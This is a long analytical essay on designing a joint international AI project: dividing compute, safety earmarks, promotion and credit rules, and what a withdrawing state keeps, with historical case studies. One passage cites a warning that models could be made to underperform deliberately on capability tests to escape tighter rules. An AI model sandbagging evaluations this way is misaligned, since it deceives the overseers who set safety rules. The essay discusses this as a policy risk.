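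The project could also release compute in stages, as teams reach agreed milestones. This limits how much compute a failing approach can use, and every team can pass its milestones. But teams will ask for milestones they know they can reach, and a team just short of one may skip checks or describe unfinished work as finished. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate risk-monitoring team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the builders don't judge their own work.

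In an internal market, teams receive credits and bid for machine time. Ai2 points out that users often know the value of their jobs better than the organisation does, but may have reasons to hide it. Prices discourage exaggeration, because a team that pays for an unimportant job has fewer credits left for important ones. However, a job's value to a team can differ from its value to the project. A team close to winning the large training run might bid heavily for one more capability experiment. A safety group might come under pressure to sell its credits if the rules allowed it.

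The price outsiders will pay for computing power can also affect research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting out compute, and that Elon Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. If a joint project could rent out its machines, finance ministries might question any research that earned less than the rent.

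### What teams spend on winning

Teams that compete for compute use some of their staff time and compute on the competition itself. A standard contest model shows how much. Suppose *n* equally able teams compete for a pool worth *V*, and each receives a share of the pool equal to its share of the total effort. A team that spends *x* when all the teams together spend *X* gains

*Vx*/*X* − *x*

Each team increases its spending until another unit would win it only one more unit from the pool, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*<sup>2</sup> = 1. Since the teams are alike, *X* = *nx*, and each spends

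*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*<sup>2</sup>

If three teams compete for 100 units of compute, each puts about 22 units' worth of effort into winning it, or about 67 in total. Each team gets a third of the pool, for a net gain of only about 11 units. If the project instead guarantees 60 units in equal shares and the teams compete for the other 40, each puts in about 9 units' worth of effort, or about 27 in total, and has a net gain of about 24.

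| Number of teams | Each team's spending, all 100 units contested | Total spending, all 100 units contested | Total spending, 60 units guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 27 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 36 |

The model assumes that teams care only about their own share, choose their effort once and cannot agree to hold back. It also assumes that their effort achieves nothing except a larger share. That last assumption is roughly true of lobbying the board or rerunning a benchmark until the score improves. But if teams compete by doing research the project needs, some of the 67 units are well spent, and guaranteed shares will reduce useful effort as well as waste.

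Waste increases when small differences in score decide large shares. Suppose each team's share is proportional to *x*<sup>*r*</sup> instead of *x*, where *x* is its effort. A team that puts in 10 per cent more effort than each of two rivals wins 35 per cent of the pool if *r* is 1, but 56 per cent if *r* is 10. When all *n* teams are alike, each spends *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*<sup>2</sup> competing for a pool worth *V*. With three teams, total spending reaches the full value of the pool when *r* is 1.5. Above that, the three teams cannot all compete at the same level, because each would do better by giving up.

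Giving a large training run to a single design is an extreme way to divide computing power, since the design with the top score gets the whole run. The project can reduce waste in earlier rounds by averaging the results of several tests and limiting how much a team's share can change at once.

### Safety as a condition or as part of the score

If leaders divide compute by capability scores, a team that raises its score by skipping precautions will receive more compute and go even faster. The leaders could correct this by adding safety evidence to the score, or by refusing to fund any team that lacks such evidence.

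Suppose the project's leaders score each team out of 100 for capability and out of 100 for safety, then add the two scores. A team with 95 for capability and 40 for safety beats a team with 65 for each, by 135 to 130. If the leaders instead require at least 60 for safety, the first team gets nothing until its safety score reaches 60. They could also reverse the result by counting safety twice, but teams would then look for the easiest ways to raise their safety scores, perhaps by training their models on the published tests.

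A pass mark gives teams no reason to do better than the minimum, and they can keep retaking the test until they get lucky. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a design's true safety mark is 55, and the test's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The design has a 16 per cent chance of passing on one attempt, but a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts. The project would therefore have to limit retakes or average all the attempts.

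*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a related comparison for American companies between a limit on each company's risk, as judged by independent assessors, and a rule about how companies divide their compute. A risk limit can reward precautions such as choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A compute rule is easier to verify, but it slows a company down whether or not that makes its work safer. The group expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and warns that companies might make models deliberately underperform on capability tests to avoid tighter rules.

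For a joint project, a safety condition looks better than a combined score because it doesn't let strong capabilities make up for missing safety evidence. But the AI Futures Project points out that limits on near-term risk may do little to encourage long-run safety research. That research would still need its own reserved share of the budget or compute.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the company disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left.

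*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They routinely refused the team's requests for more between quarters. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

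One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team also depended on Sutskever using his influence to argue for compute. Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when he voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

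Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If a company's compute grows fourfold each year, an amount equal to 20 per cent today will be 5 per cent after one year and little more than 1 per cent after two. A joint project should therefore define the compute it reserves for safety teams as a share of current compute, adjusted for the speed of the chips. It should also publish how much compute these teams receive and state who, if anyone, can refuse their requests for it.

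### Keeping safety compute for safety

Even with a clear definition of safety research, teams could use safety compute for capability research, and much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of work done with safety compute, with limited exceptions, so that no one has to separate the two kinds of research. A company that used safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

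Teams in a joint project could publish only to each other, so that outsiders would not learn the methods. But a team might keep its best code out of safety experiments to hide it from rivals, which would make the experiments less relevant to the newest models. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of perhaps 5 per cent of all compute, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. If the rule worked, the minimum would rise to about 25 per cent.

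*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of compute for safety work: customers and capability research. In the model's starting case, a laboratory uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Halving the research share slows progress by only about 29 per cent, because research speed depends on the square root of compute. But slower research also finishes later, so customers wait longer for the compute it will free. Taking compute from customers now sacrifices less if they could later use all of that freed compute, while taking it from research sacrifices less if they could use little of it. A joint project with few customers would have to take most of its safety compute from research in either case.

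Gan also finds that if customers pay, the project should provide more safety compute relative to customer use early on, because early knowledge makes all later work safer. In the main scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The scenario is hypothetical, but the advice on timing makes sense for a project that expects the danger to grow. In the model, fixing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

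### Compute disputes and a neutral office

Disputes over compute have contributed to departures from AI companies. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how models could keep learning without losing what they already knew. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes a stand-off between Tworek and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising.

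OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the Financial Times that researchers who didn't work on language models had often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Without test results, they would have had less evidence to support their next request. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said such research still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true if most of that research concerned language models.

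Google also had disputes over compute, even after one laboratory took over building its largest models. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who became Gemini's co-lead. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut their compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, though the cut may not have been the reason.

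Someone who has committed a laboratory to one method is badly placed to judge requests to fund an alternative, though Pachocki may have been right about Tworek's approach. A joint project could give control of all its computers to an office with no design of its own in the competition. Because the office would not be qualified to decide which science was better, it would apply the shares the leaders had set and publish any change, so that nobody could quietly cut a team's compute.

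*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records such an office would need. For each research job, a company would log the person responsible, the chips, the time, the code and the data, along with any other jobs it had started. People and AI systems would then classify the work as capability research or something else. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An outside auditor would check the report.

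Dean and Larsen think the basic version of this system would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size may still be too large for enforcing a small earmark. In their example of a company's accounts, research that does not advance capabilities uses only 4 per cent of all compute. If the 6 per cent is also a share of all compute, the error could be larger than that whole category.

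An office that controlled the machines could record each team's compute use itself instead of relying on the teams' reports. It would still know more about how much compute a team had used than about how good the work was.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project used several of these rules at once. It started in 1990 to read the 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. Twenty centres in China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the US each read different regions. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who helped run the project for its main American and British funders, explain in *The Human Genome Project* that no single authority controlled the money.

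Centres were supposed to get credit only for DNA sequence that met a quality standard, so a centre that worked quickly but carelessly would not get credit for the extra output. The standard allowed at most one error in 10,000 bases. According to *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999), a stretch of DNA also had to be at least 30,000 bases long and free of gaps to count as finished.

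Among the centres that met the standard, output and cost helped to decide who received more money. In early 1999 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reviewed the pilot centres that had finished at least 15 million bases. It gave three of them $81.6 million, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre in England. According to California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, the American decision narrowed the field from eight university groups to "the three most productive centers". By December, however, NHGRI was also funding four smaller centres for work on human DNA.

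Collins and colleagues say that this approach let the US National Institutes of Health support successful centres and phase out those that fell short on output and cost. The cost of a finished base fell from 20–30 cents in early 1999 to 9 cents or less by November 2002. Better sequencing machines also lowered costs, so the funding rule explains only part of the drop.

The Human Genome Project's sequencing centres had little to gain from hiding their results, because in 1996 they agreed to put new DNA sequences into public databases within 24 hours. From 1998 the five largest centres also held a weekly call where they took turns presenting a technical advance. The first calls were "somewhat prickly", because the centres had been competing for the same money a few months earlier. A joint AI project could set a similar deadline for its teams to share safety findings with each other, though publishing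 its model weights would be dangerous.

Centres also checked each other's work. In an exercise that began in September 1997, organisers sent each of 37 samples of finished sequence to two other centres, which reassembled the sequence from the original data and read doubtful parts again. One sample was the wrong piece of DNA. Of the other 36 samples, 22 met the accuracy standard even on the harsher of the two reports, while three contained almost half of all the single-base errors. The two checkers agreed on a sample's general quality in 28 of 37 cases, but they often found different individual errors, as Felsenfeld and colleagues report.

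In December 1999 NHGRI decided to replace these exchanges with an independent checking centre, which would get about $2.8 million in its first year. NHGRI's *A Quality Assessment Center for Genomic DNA Sequence* (1999) explains that mutual checking took time away from production, could be inconsistent, and relied on checkers who were in effect competing with the groups they checked. This experience favours having permanent checkers, rather than rival builders, check each team's work, even when that work is much easier to check than an AI model.

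Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues at Stanford University later examined 34 million bases from seven centres. In *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, they reported that all seven met the accuracy standard, with error rates from one wrong base in about 25,000 to one in about 154,000. The project announced its essentially complete sequence in April 2003, more than two years early and for less than planned. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) describes 2.85 billion bases with 341 gaps and about one error per 100,000 bases, a tenth of the error rate the standard allowed.

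The Stanford group also found 13 larger errors, each affecting at least 50 bases. Schmutz and colleagues traced most of them to differences in how strictly the centres applied the rule against gaps, and they listed pressure to produce among the reasons for those differences. The rule allowed exceptions for difficult regions, so centres had to use their judgement.

Safety evidence for AI would depend much more on judgement than the genome checks did. The genome checkers could settle most disagreements by reading the same DNA again, but an AI project has no comparable way to find out whether a new model is safe. Its teams might also compete more fiercely than the genome centres did, because those centres worked on different regions and put all their finished sequence into the same genome.

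## Rules for promotion, pay and credit

Researchers in a joint project will still compete for promotion, pay and recognition, however fairly the project divides its compute. Someone who can win a senior post by outperforming a colleague has a reason to work harder, but also a reason not to help that colleague.

### A prize for coming first

Economists call a contest for fixed prizes a tournament. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the standard model, in which two workers compete and the one with the higher output gets the larger of two salaries, however narrow the win. Their effort depends on the gap between the salaries, not on how high both are. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's pay may triple on promotion to president. The prospect of the rise makes all the vice-presidents work harder, even though the winner's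 skills have not tripled. Tournaments suit jobs in which it is easier to see who did better than to measure what each person did, as is often the case in research.

Workers can also win by holding a rival back. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, quote Lazear's definition of sabotage as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. It covers keeping a useful result secret as well as breaking equipment. Suppose each worker's output is their own effort, *e*, minus the rival's sabotage, *s*, plus luck. Leaving luck aside, worker 1's lead over worker 2 is

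(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) − (*e*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>) = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>

When two workers compete for a promotion, a worker gains the same lead from improving their own work by one unit as from setting the rival's back by one. If the promotion is worth $200,000 and each unit of lead adds two percentage points to the chance of getting it, either action is worth $4,000 to the worker. Doubling the pay gap between winner and loser doubles the reward for both effort and sabotage. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, therefore argues for narrower pay gaps among people whose employer compares them with each other.

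Saboteurs hide what they do, so evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey in which Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. They also describe how some Microsoft employees, who were ranked against their colleagues, withheld information to stop others from getting ahead. They note that most sabotage targets the most capable competitor. In an AI project, that could be the person or team whose work the project most needs.

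### Envelopes and prize gaps

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to address letters and stuff envelopes for half an hour. Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, and the best in each group also won a $25 bonus. In both cases the students also counted and rated each other's envelopes. In a third version, these ratings helped to decide everyone's pay and who won the bonus. A postal worker with no stake in the outcome then checked all the envelopes.

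| How students earned money | Average envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Per envelope, with a bonus for the best | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| The same bonus, with rivals' ratings counted | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students more productive, except when their rivals helped decide who won it. In that case they produced less than students who had no bonus to compete for. Only 60 per cent of them expected the others to count their work correctly, and this distrust statistically accounted for the fall in output. Rivals did undercount the most productive students, and in nine cases recorded their output as zero. A project that asked competing teams to rate each other for promotion could get the same result. It would do better to use raters who, like the postal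 worker, have nothing to gain from the outcome.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, measured how sabotage changes with the size of the prize. In their experiment, 336 students played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student, the manager, set the total pay and the gap between the winner's and losers' pay. The other three then chose how much to spend on raising their own output and, in most versions, on lowering both rivals' output.

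Each extra point in the pay gap raised effort by 0.110 points and sabotage by 0.041. Because each point of sabotage reduced the output of two rivals, sabotage cancelled about three-quarters of the gain from the extra effort. With the largest gap, 192 points, effort was about 21 points higher than under equal pay and sabotage about 8 points higher. Average output rose by only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

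Higher total pay, by contrast, increased effort without increasing sabotage. Players sabotaged each other less when the instructions called the harmful option "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label. The biggest improvement came when all four players could send each other messages. Managers then chose equal pay in 60 per cent of rounds instead of 29 per cent, and average output more than doubled. However, messages no longer affected effort or sabotage by the last round, when players had no future cooperation to protect. Researchers about to leave a joint project would be in much the same position.

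Both experiments used students and small sums of money, and in the second the players only chose numbers. They are good evidence that prize gaps can encourage sabotage, but a joint project cannot use them to predict how much sabotage to expect from scientists who care about their work and reputations.

### When only speed is measured

Even a researcher with no rival may neglect safety if promotion depends on other work. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. A strong reward for a measured task draws time away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on what the tests don't measure.

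Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week between raising a model's benchmark scores and checking its safety. She values careful work, but each extra hour of checking matters less to her than the last; say the *h*-th hour is worth 20 − *h* to her. Each hour on benchmarks is worth *b* to her because it improves her promotion prospects. She will check for 20 − *b* hours, the point at which another hour of checking is worth no more to her than an hour on benchmarks. If *b* is 5, she spends 15 hours a week on checks. If *b* is 15, she spends 5, and at 20 she stops checking. She values careful work just as much in each case, but she gives up more by checking when benchmark work does more for her promotion prospects.

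Benchmark gains appeal to promotion committees because they can be measured within days. A careful researcher's main achievement may be preventing an accident, which is harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom show that when a job combines both kinds of work, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks very well. They also suggest putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A project could reward the engineers who keep its data centres running for results, and pay those who design and check models a salary that does not depend on the year's scores.

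Some people will do less work if their pay is fixed. The project would still have to decide whom to promote, and a committee that ignores benchmark scores may choose people based on friendship or nationality. The committee could read a sample of each candidate's work, including failed experiments, and ask whether the candidate reported the problems promptly. This would take more of senior researchers' time than comparing benchmark scores.

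### Five rules and how they can fail

One rule would pay every member of staff a bonus of *B* for each unit of the project's total output. A unit of effort is then worth *Wg* + *B* to a worker and a unit of sabotage is worth *Wg* − *B*, so a worker gains nothing from sabotage once *B* is at least *Wg*. In the earlier example *Wg* is $4,000, so a project with 500 staff would have to pay out $2 million for each unit of output. Cutting the promotion gap from $200,000 to $20,000 would make this much cheaper, because a bonus of $400 each, or $200,000 in total, would then be enough.

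A shared bonus encourages free riding, since someone who does less still gets nearly the same amount. If a project divided a tenth of its gains equally among 500 people, a researcher who added $1 million of value would receive $200 for it. Narrower pay gaps may reduce effort only modestly, though. In a field experiment reported in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019), a tournament prize increased working time and effort by over 80 per cent, but a smaller prize or payment by output produced similar effort. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* argues that a firm can gain from promising identical pay to teammates of differing ability, because none of them can then profit from undermining the others.

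Another rule would give promotion credit for finding faults in another team's model. This turns a rival's motive to criticise into useful work, but researchers may submit many trivial reports. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. An independent office could grade each report by the severity of the fault and deduct credit for careless reports. Researchers might also save a serious fault until just before the project chooses a design, when it would do the rival most harm. Credit should therefore shrink the longer a researcher waits to report a fault, and a team that reports a fault in its own model should get as much credit as an outsider would.

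Rotation gives people a stake in more than one team. A researcher who may join the other team next year has little reason to damage its work or insult its leader. But people carry their assumptions with them. If a fifth of each team moves every year, about half of its original members will have left after three years, and by then the teams may use similar methods and make similar errors. The project could rotate engineers and checkers freely while keeping each team's scientific leaders in place until the comparison.

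Guaranteeing jobs to staff whose team is closed would raise the losers' prize, which narrows *W* and lowers enmity. But some staff might work less hard, and the project could end up with senior people it has no suitable work for. Limiting the guarantee to two or three years at the same grade would reduce these problems. The guarantee should also cover access to compute, because a researcher who keeps a salary but cannot run experiments has still lost a great deal.

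Staff who dissent need their pay protected as well as their jobs. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed exit agreements promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition after journalists reported it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, lets employees file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel then reviews. Even with such a procedure, managers can quietly punish critics by assigning them dull work, and employees who expect to be dismissed for good reasons can file objections to protect themselves. A panel from outside the critic's team could judge the objection on its merits and check a year later whether the critic's assignments or promotion had suffered.

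### Staff whose careers lie at home

Project rules will have little effect on researchers who expect their next promotion to come from outside the project. CERN's convention forbids its director-general and staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government or other outside authority, and forbids member states from trying to influence them. CERN itself hires its roughly 2,700 staff and decides their promotions.

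More than 10,000 visiting scientists also use CERN, and most are employed by universities and institutes at home. They do much of the work on the detectors and most of the analysis. Having an outside employer seldom creates a conflict for them, because their universities want the same published results that CERN does. But a seconded AI researcher's home employer might want to use the project's methods in its own products, or want the project to choose its design over others.

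A written promise of independence is weaker when someone outside the organisation controls the person's career. The European Commission forbids national experts on loan from governments to take instructions from those governments, but the experts' home employers keep paying their salaries. An expert who knows which decision the ministry at home would prefer can favour it without being told to. ITER's deputy directors had a similar conflict of loyalties.

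Shares create a similar problem for researchers who come from companies. Someone with $5 million of stock in their home company gains $500,000 if the price rises by 10 per cent, which could easily happen if the project chose that company's design. A bonus from the project would hardly match that. The project could require staff to exchange such shares for a stake in the project, though this would be expensive and some of the best researchers might refuse.

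Direct employment is therefore better for people who choose between designs, allocate compute or judge safety. But an international organisation may struggle to match company pay, and permanent staff can become reluctant to criticise the only employer in their field. A secondee with a guaranteed job at home may speak more freely. For other posts, the project could accept secondees for at least three years, write the assessments that their home employers use for promotion, and let them apply for permanent posts before their secondments end.

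### Thousands of authors

Large physics collaborations reduce competition for credit by giving it to nearly everyone. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. ATLAS normally lists its authors alphabetically. New members qualify as authors by doing technical work, such as calibrating equipment or writing shared software, usually over about a year. They then generally sign its papers, including those based on analyses they did not carry out.

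Shared authorship rewards maintenance work that might otherwise go unrecognised, and nobody loses a place on the paper by helping a colleague. In an AI project, the engineers who clean data or repair failed runs could sign the report on the final model, as could the team whose design was not chosen, since its experiments showed what to avoid.

Employers can learn little about any one physicist from an author list with thousands of names. Young physicists depend on recommendation letters, conference talks and posts as group leaders to show what they did, so they compete partly for those instead. A few members may also do only the minimum needed to qualify for authorship. A joint AI project could add a record of who proposed each method, ran each experiment and found each fault. The record should leave minor contributions unranked, because researchers would compete over its entries if it were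 too detailed.

ATLAS and CMS keep separate author lists for most of their papers, so shared authorship makes cooperation easier within each collaboration, but the two collaborations remain rivals. A project with competing teams would need a rule for crediting ideas that pass from one team to another.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows what can happen without such a rule. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on related equations, using AI tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, had been solved. In response, they raced to solve all the open ones with a new internal model. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit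 controversy* that the effort cost millions of dollars.

Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. According to Mills, he also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used the pair's data. He apologised for the poor state of the pair's papers, which he said they had released early because of outside pressure.

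OpenAI gives a different account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. The company says that after finishing its proof, it contacted them to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority, and let them see its prompts. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and points out that its own Euler result concerned the case without one. OpenAI says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

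The public evidence does not show whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's. Their similar approaches are weak evidence of influence, because both groups built on the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Charles Fefferman called those two the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also credited Fan Zheng with work on that strategy. Within about a week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

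OpenAI's AI agents, which had no careers or author order to compete over, cooperated much more easily than the people did. The company divided the agents into groups, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

Human teams in a joint project would have those worries, and might also run their experiments on the same machines and put unpublished ideas into the same AI model. Anyone who could read the records of this work could follow a rival's progress. The project should log who opens these records, and bar teams from training models on each other's private sessions without permission. Otherwise, cautious researchers may keep their best ideas out of the shared tools, which would slow their work and hide it from safety monitors.

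The project could also let researchers establish priority before they share an idea. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed, dated envelopes for this purpose since the eighteenth century. A team could deposit a description of its method and then discuss it openly, without fear that a larger team would finish first and take all the credit. Some teams would deposit vague claims to as many ideas as possible, so a deposit should count only if it contains enough detail for someone else to test the idea. Each deposit should also have a set opening date. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy an envelope in 1940, and nobody opened it until 2000, long after others had rediscovered much of what was inside.

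## What each structure leaves to a member that withdraws

Sealed deposits settle who had an idea first, but a government can still leave the project and call the idea's inventors home. A government's breakaway capability is what it could build alone after leaving, and it depends heavily on how the project organised its teams.

Supporters of an integrated team argue that national teams make it easy for a member to leave. A national team has its own staff, code and leaders, and perhaps its own data centre, so its government could withdraw and begin training a rival model within weeks. Supporters of national teams see the same ability as insurance in case the host country takes over the project or shuts other members out, as Congress did to Britain in 1946. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out of any AI agreement, because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. If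 the agreement leaves them too little freedom, they are more likely to break it.

Members who expect the project to break up can start racing again while they are all still in it. In the race model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs a 33 per cent risk of disaster if enmity is 0.3. Suppose both teams now think the project has a one in five chance of collapsing, and each would consider a rival's success after a collapse as bad as a disaster. Enmity then rises to 0.44 (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1), and the risk of disaster rises to 55 per cent.

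The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar danger in nuclear disarmament. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he predicted that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, and would prepare to strike each other's nuclear facilities first. Alex Bollfrass replied that such a world would be far more stable than Schelling suggested, even in a crisis. Their disagreement matters most where states can rebuild quickly, so a joint AI project needs to know how long a departing member would take to catch up.

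### What a state could take home

| | Integrated team | Competing teams | National teams | Staged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Its own citizens, if they agree to go; they may lack specialists in some areas | Its own citizens, drawn from several teams and used to different methods | A complete team that already works together | A complete team during research, if home employers kept their staff together; after the merger, its own citizens |
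| Algorithmic knowledge | Most of the project's methods, because staff share code | The methods of every team in which its citizens worked | All its own methods, plus whatever other states shared | Its own methods at first, then nearly everyone's after the merger |
| Data centres on its soil | Those the project built there, but the operators may answer to the project | Those the project built there, perhaps running several teams' work | All of them, with operators who already answer to the state | Research machines, and perhaps part of the cluster for the large run |
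| Model weights | The best model, if the state hosts a complete copy it can decrypt; otherwise none | Any team's model that it hosts and can decrypt | Its own complete model, if it built a rival version; little if it supplied only a part | Smaller research models, then possibly the final model if it hosts a usable copy |

A staged structure is most vulnerable to a withdrawal just after the teams merge. A member that brought one good method could leave with everyone else's methods, and it would no longer need the others to finish its research.

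The US-led partnership that Belfield proposes leaves allies with the least. It would put all the computing clusters in the US, have the American national security community protect them, and let partners withdraw whenever they liked. An ally that left would take home little except its people and what they remembered. If the US ended the partnership, it would keep the clusters and the model weights.

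A project cannot detain its researchers, and few people have relevant experience. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking these experts to check that they are not working on secret national projects. Tracking cannot stop a state that leaves openly, but the project could offer its researchers permanent jobs and residence in another country. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, used a similar incentive when it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

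### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In early 1946 the US was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked a board of advisers to draw up a plan for international control. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspectors. Lilienthal's board thought the danger would remain very great as long as countries competed to develop atomic energy. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with an international staff, to do all the dangerous work. The authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made bomb material and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running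 low-risk power reactors. The board also expected an organisation that did research to attract better scientists than one that only policed others.

Because the authority could not have defended its plants against the countries around them, the board wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". A country that seized the plants on its territory would gain no immediate advantage, because others would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Small stockpiles, and plants designed to be hard to misuse, would help preserve that delay.

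The board knew it could not balance knowledge in the same way. It expected atomic knowledge to become widely known, and proposed that the US release its secrets in stages. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, learning the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. The rival would still need a major programme lasting many years, because building plants was slow.

Running a finished AI model requires no such programme. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. A state that seized a data centre holding a usable copy could run the model the same day. The seizure would still be a clear warning, but other countries would have hardly any time to respond. Balance works better for the next model, because training it still takes many chips.

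Forethought's plan only partly balances the chips among members. The US would host half of the project's compute, and if the other eight founding members shared the rest equally, each would have a sixteenth. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, one of these eight states would need about 19 months (ln 16 / ln 6 = 1.55 years) to match a model made with all the project's compute. The US would need about five months, as would the other eight if they stayed together. The 19-month figure is optimistic, because a small state would probably improve its algorithms more slowly alone.

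Nobody tested the atomic plan. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the result. The original plan also favoured the US during the transition, because some plants would stay on American soil. The board told Americans that this would leave them well placed if the plan broke down, which probably did not reassure the Soviet Union.

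### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

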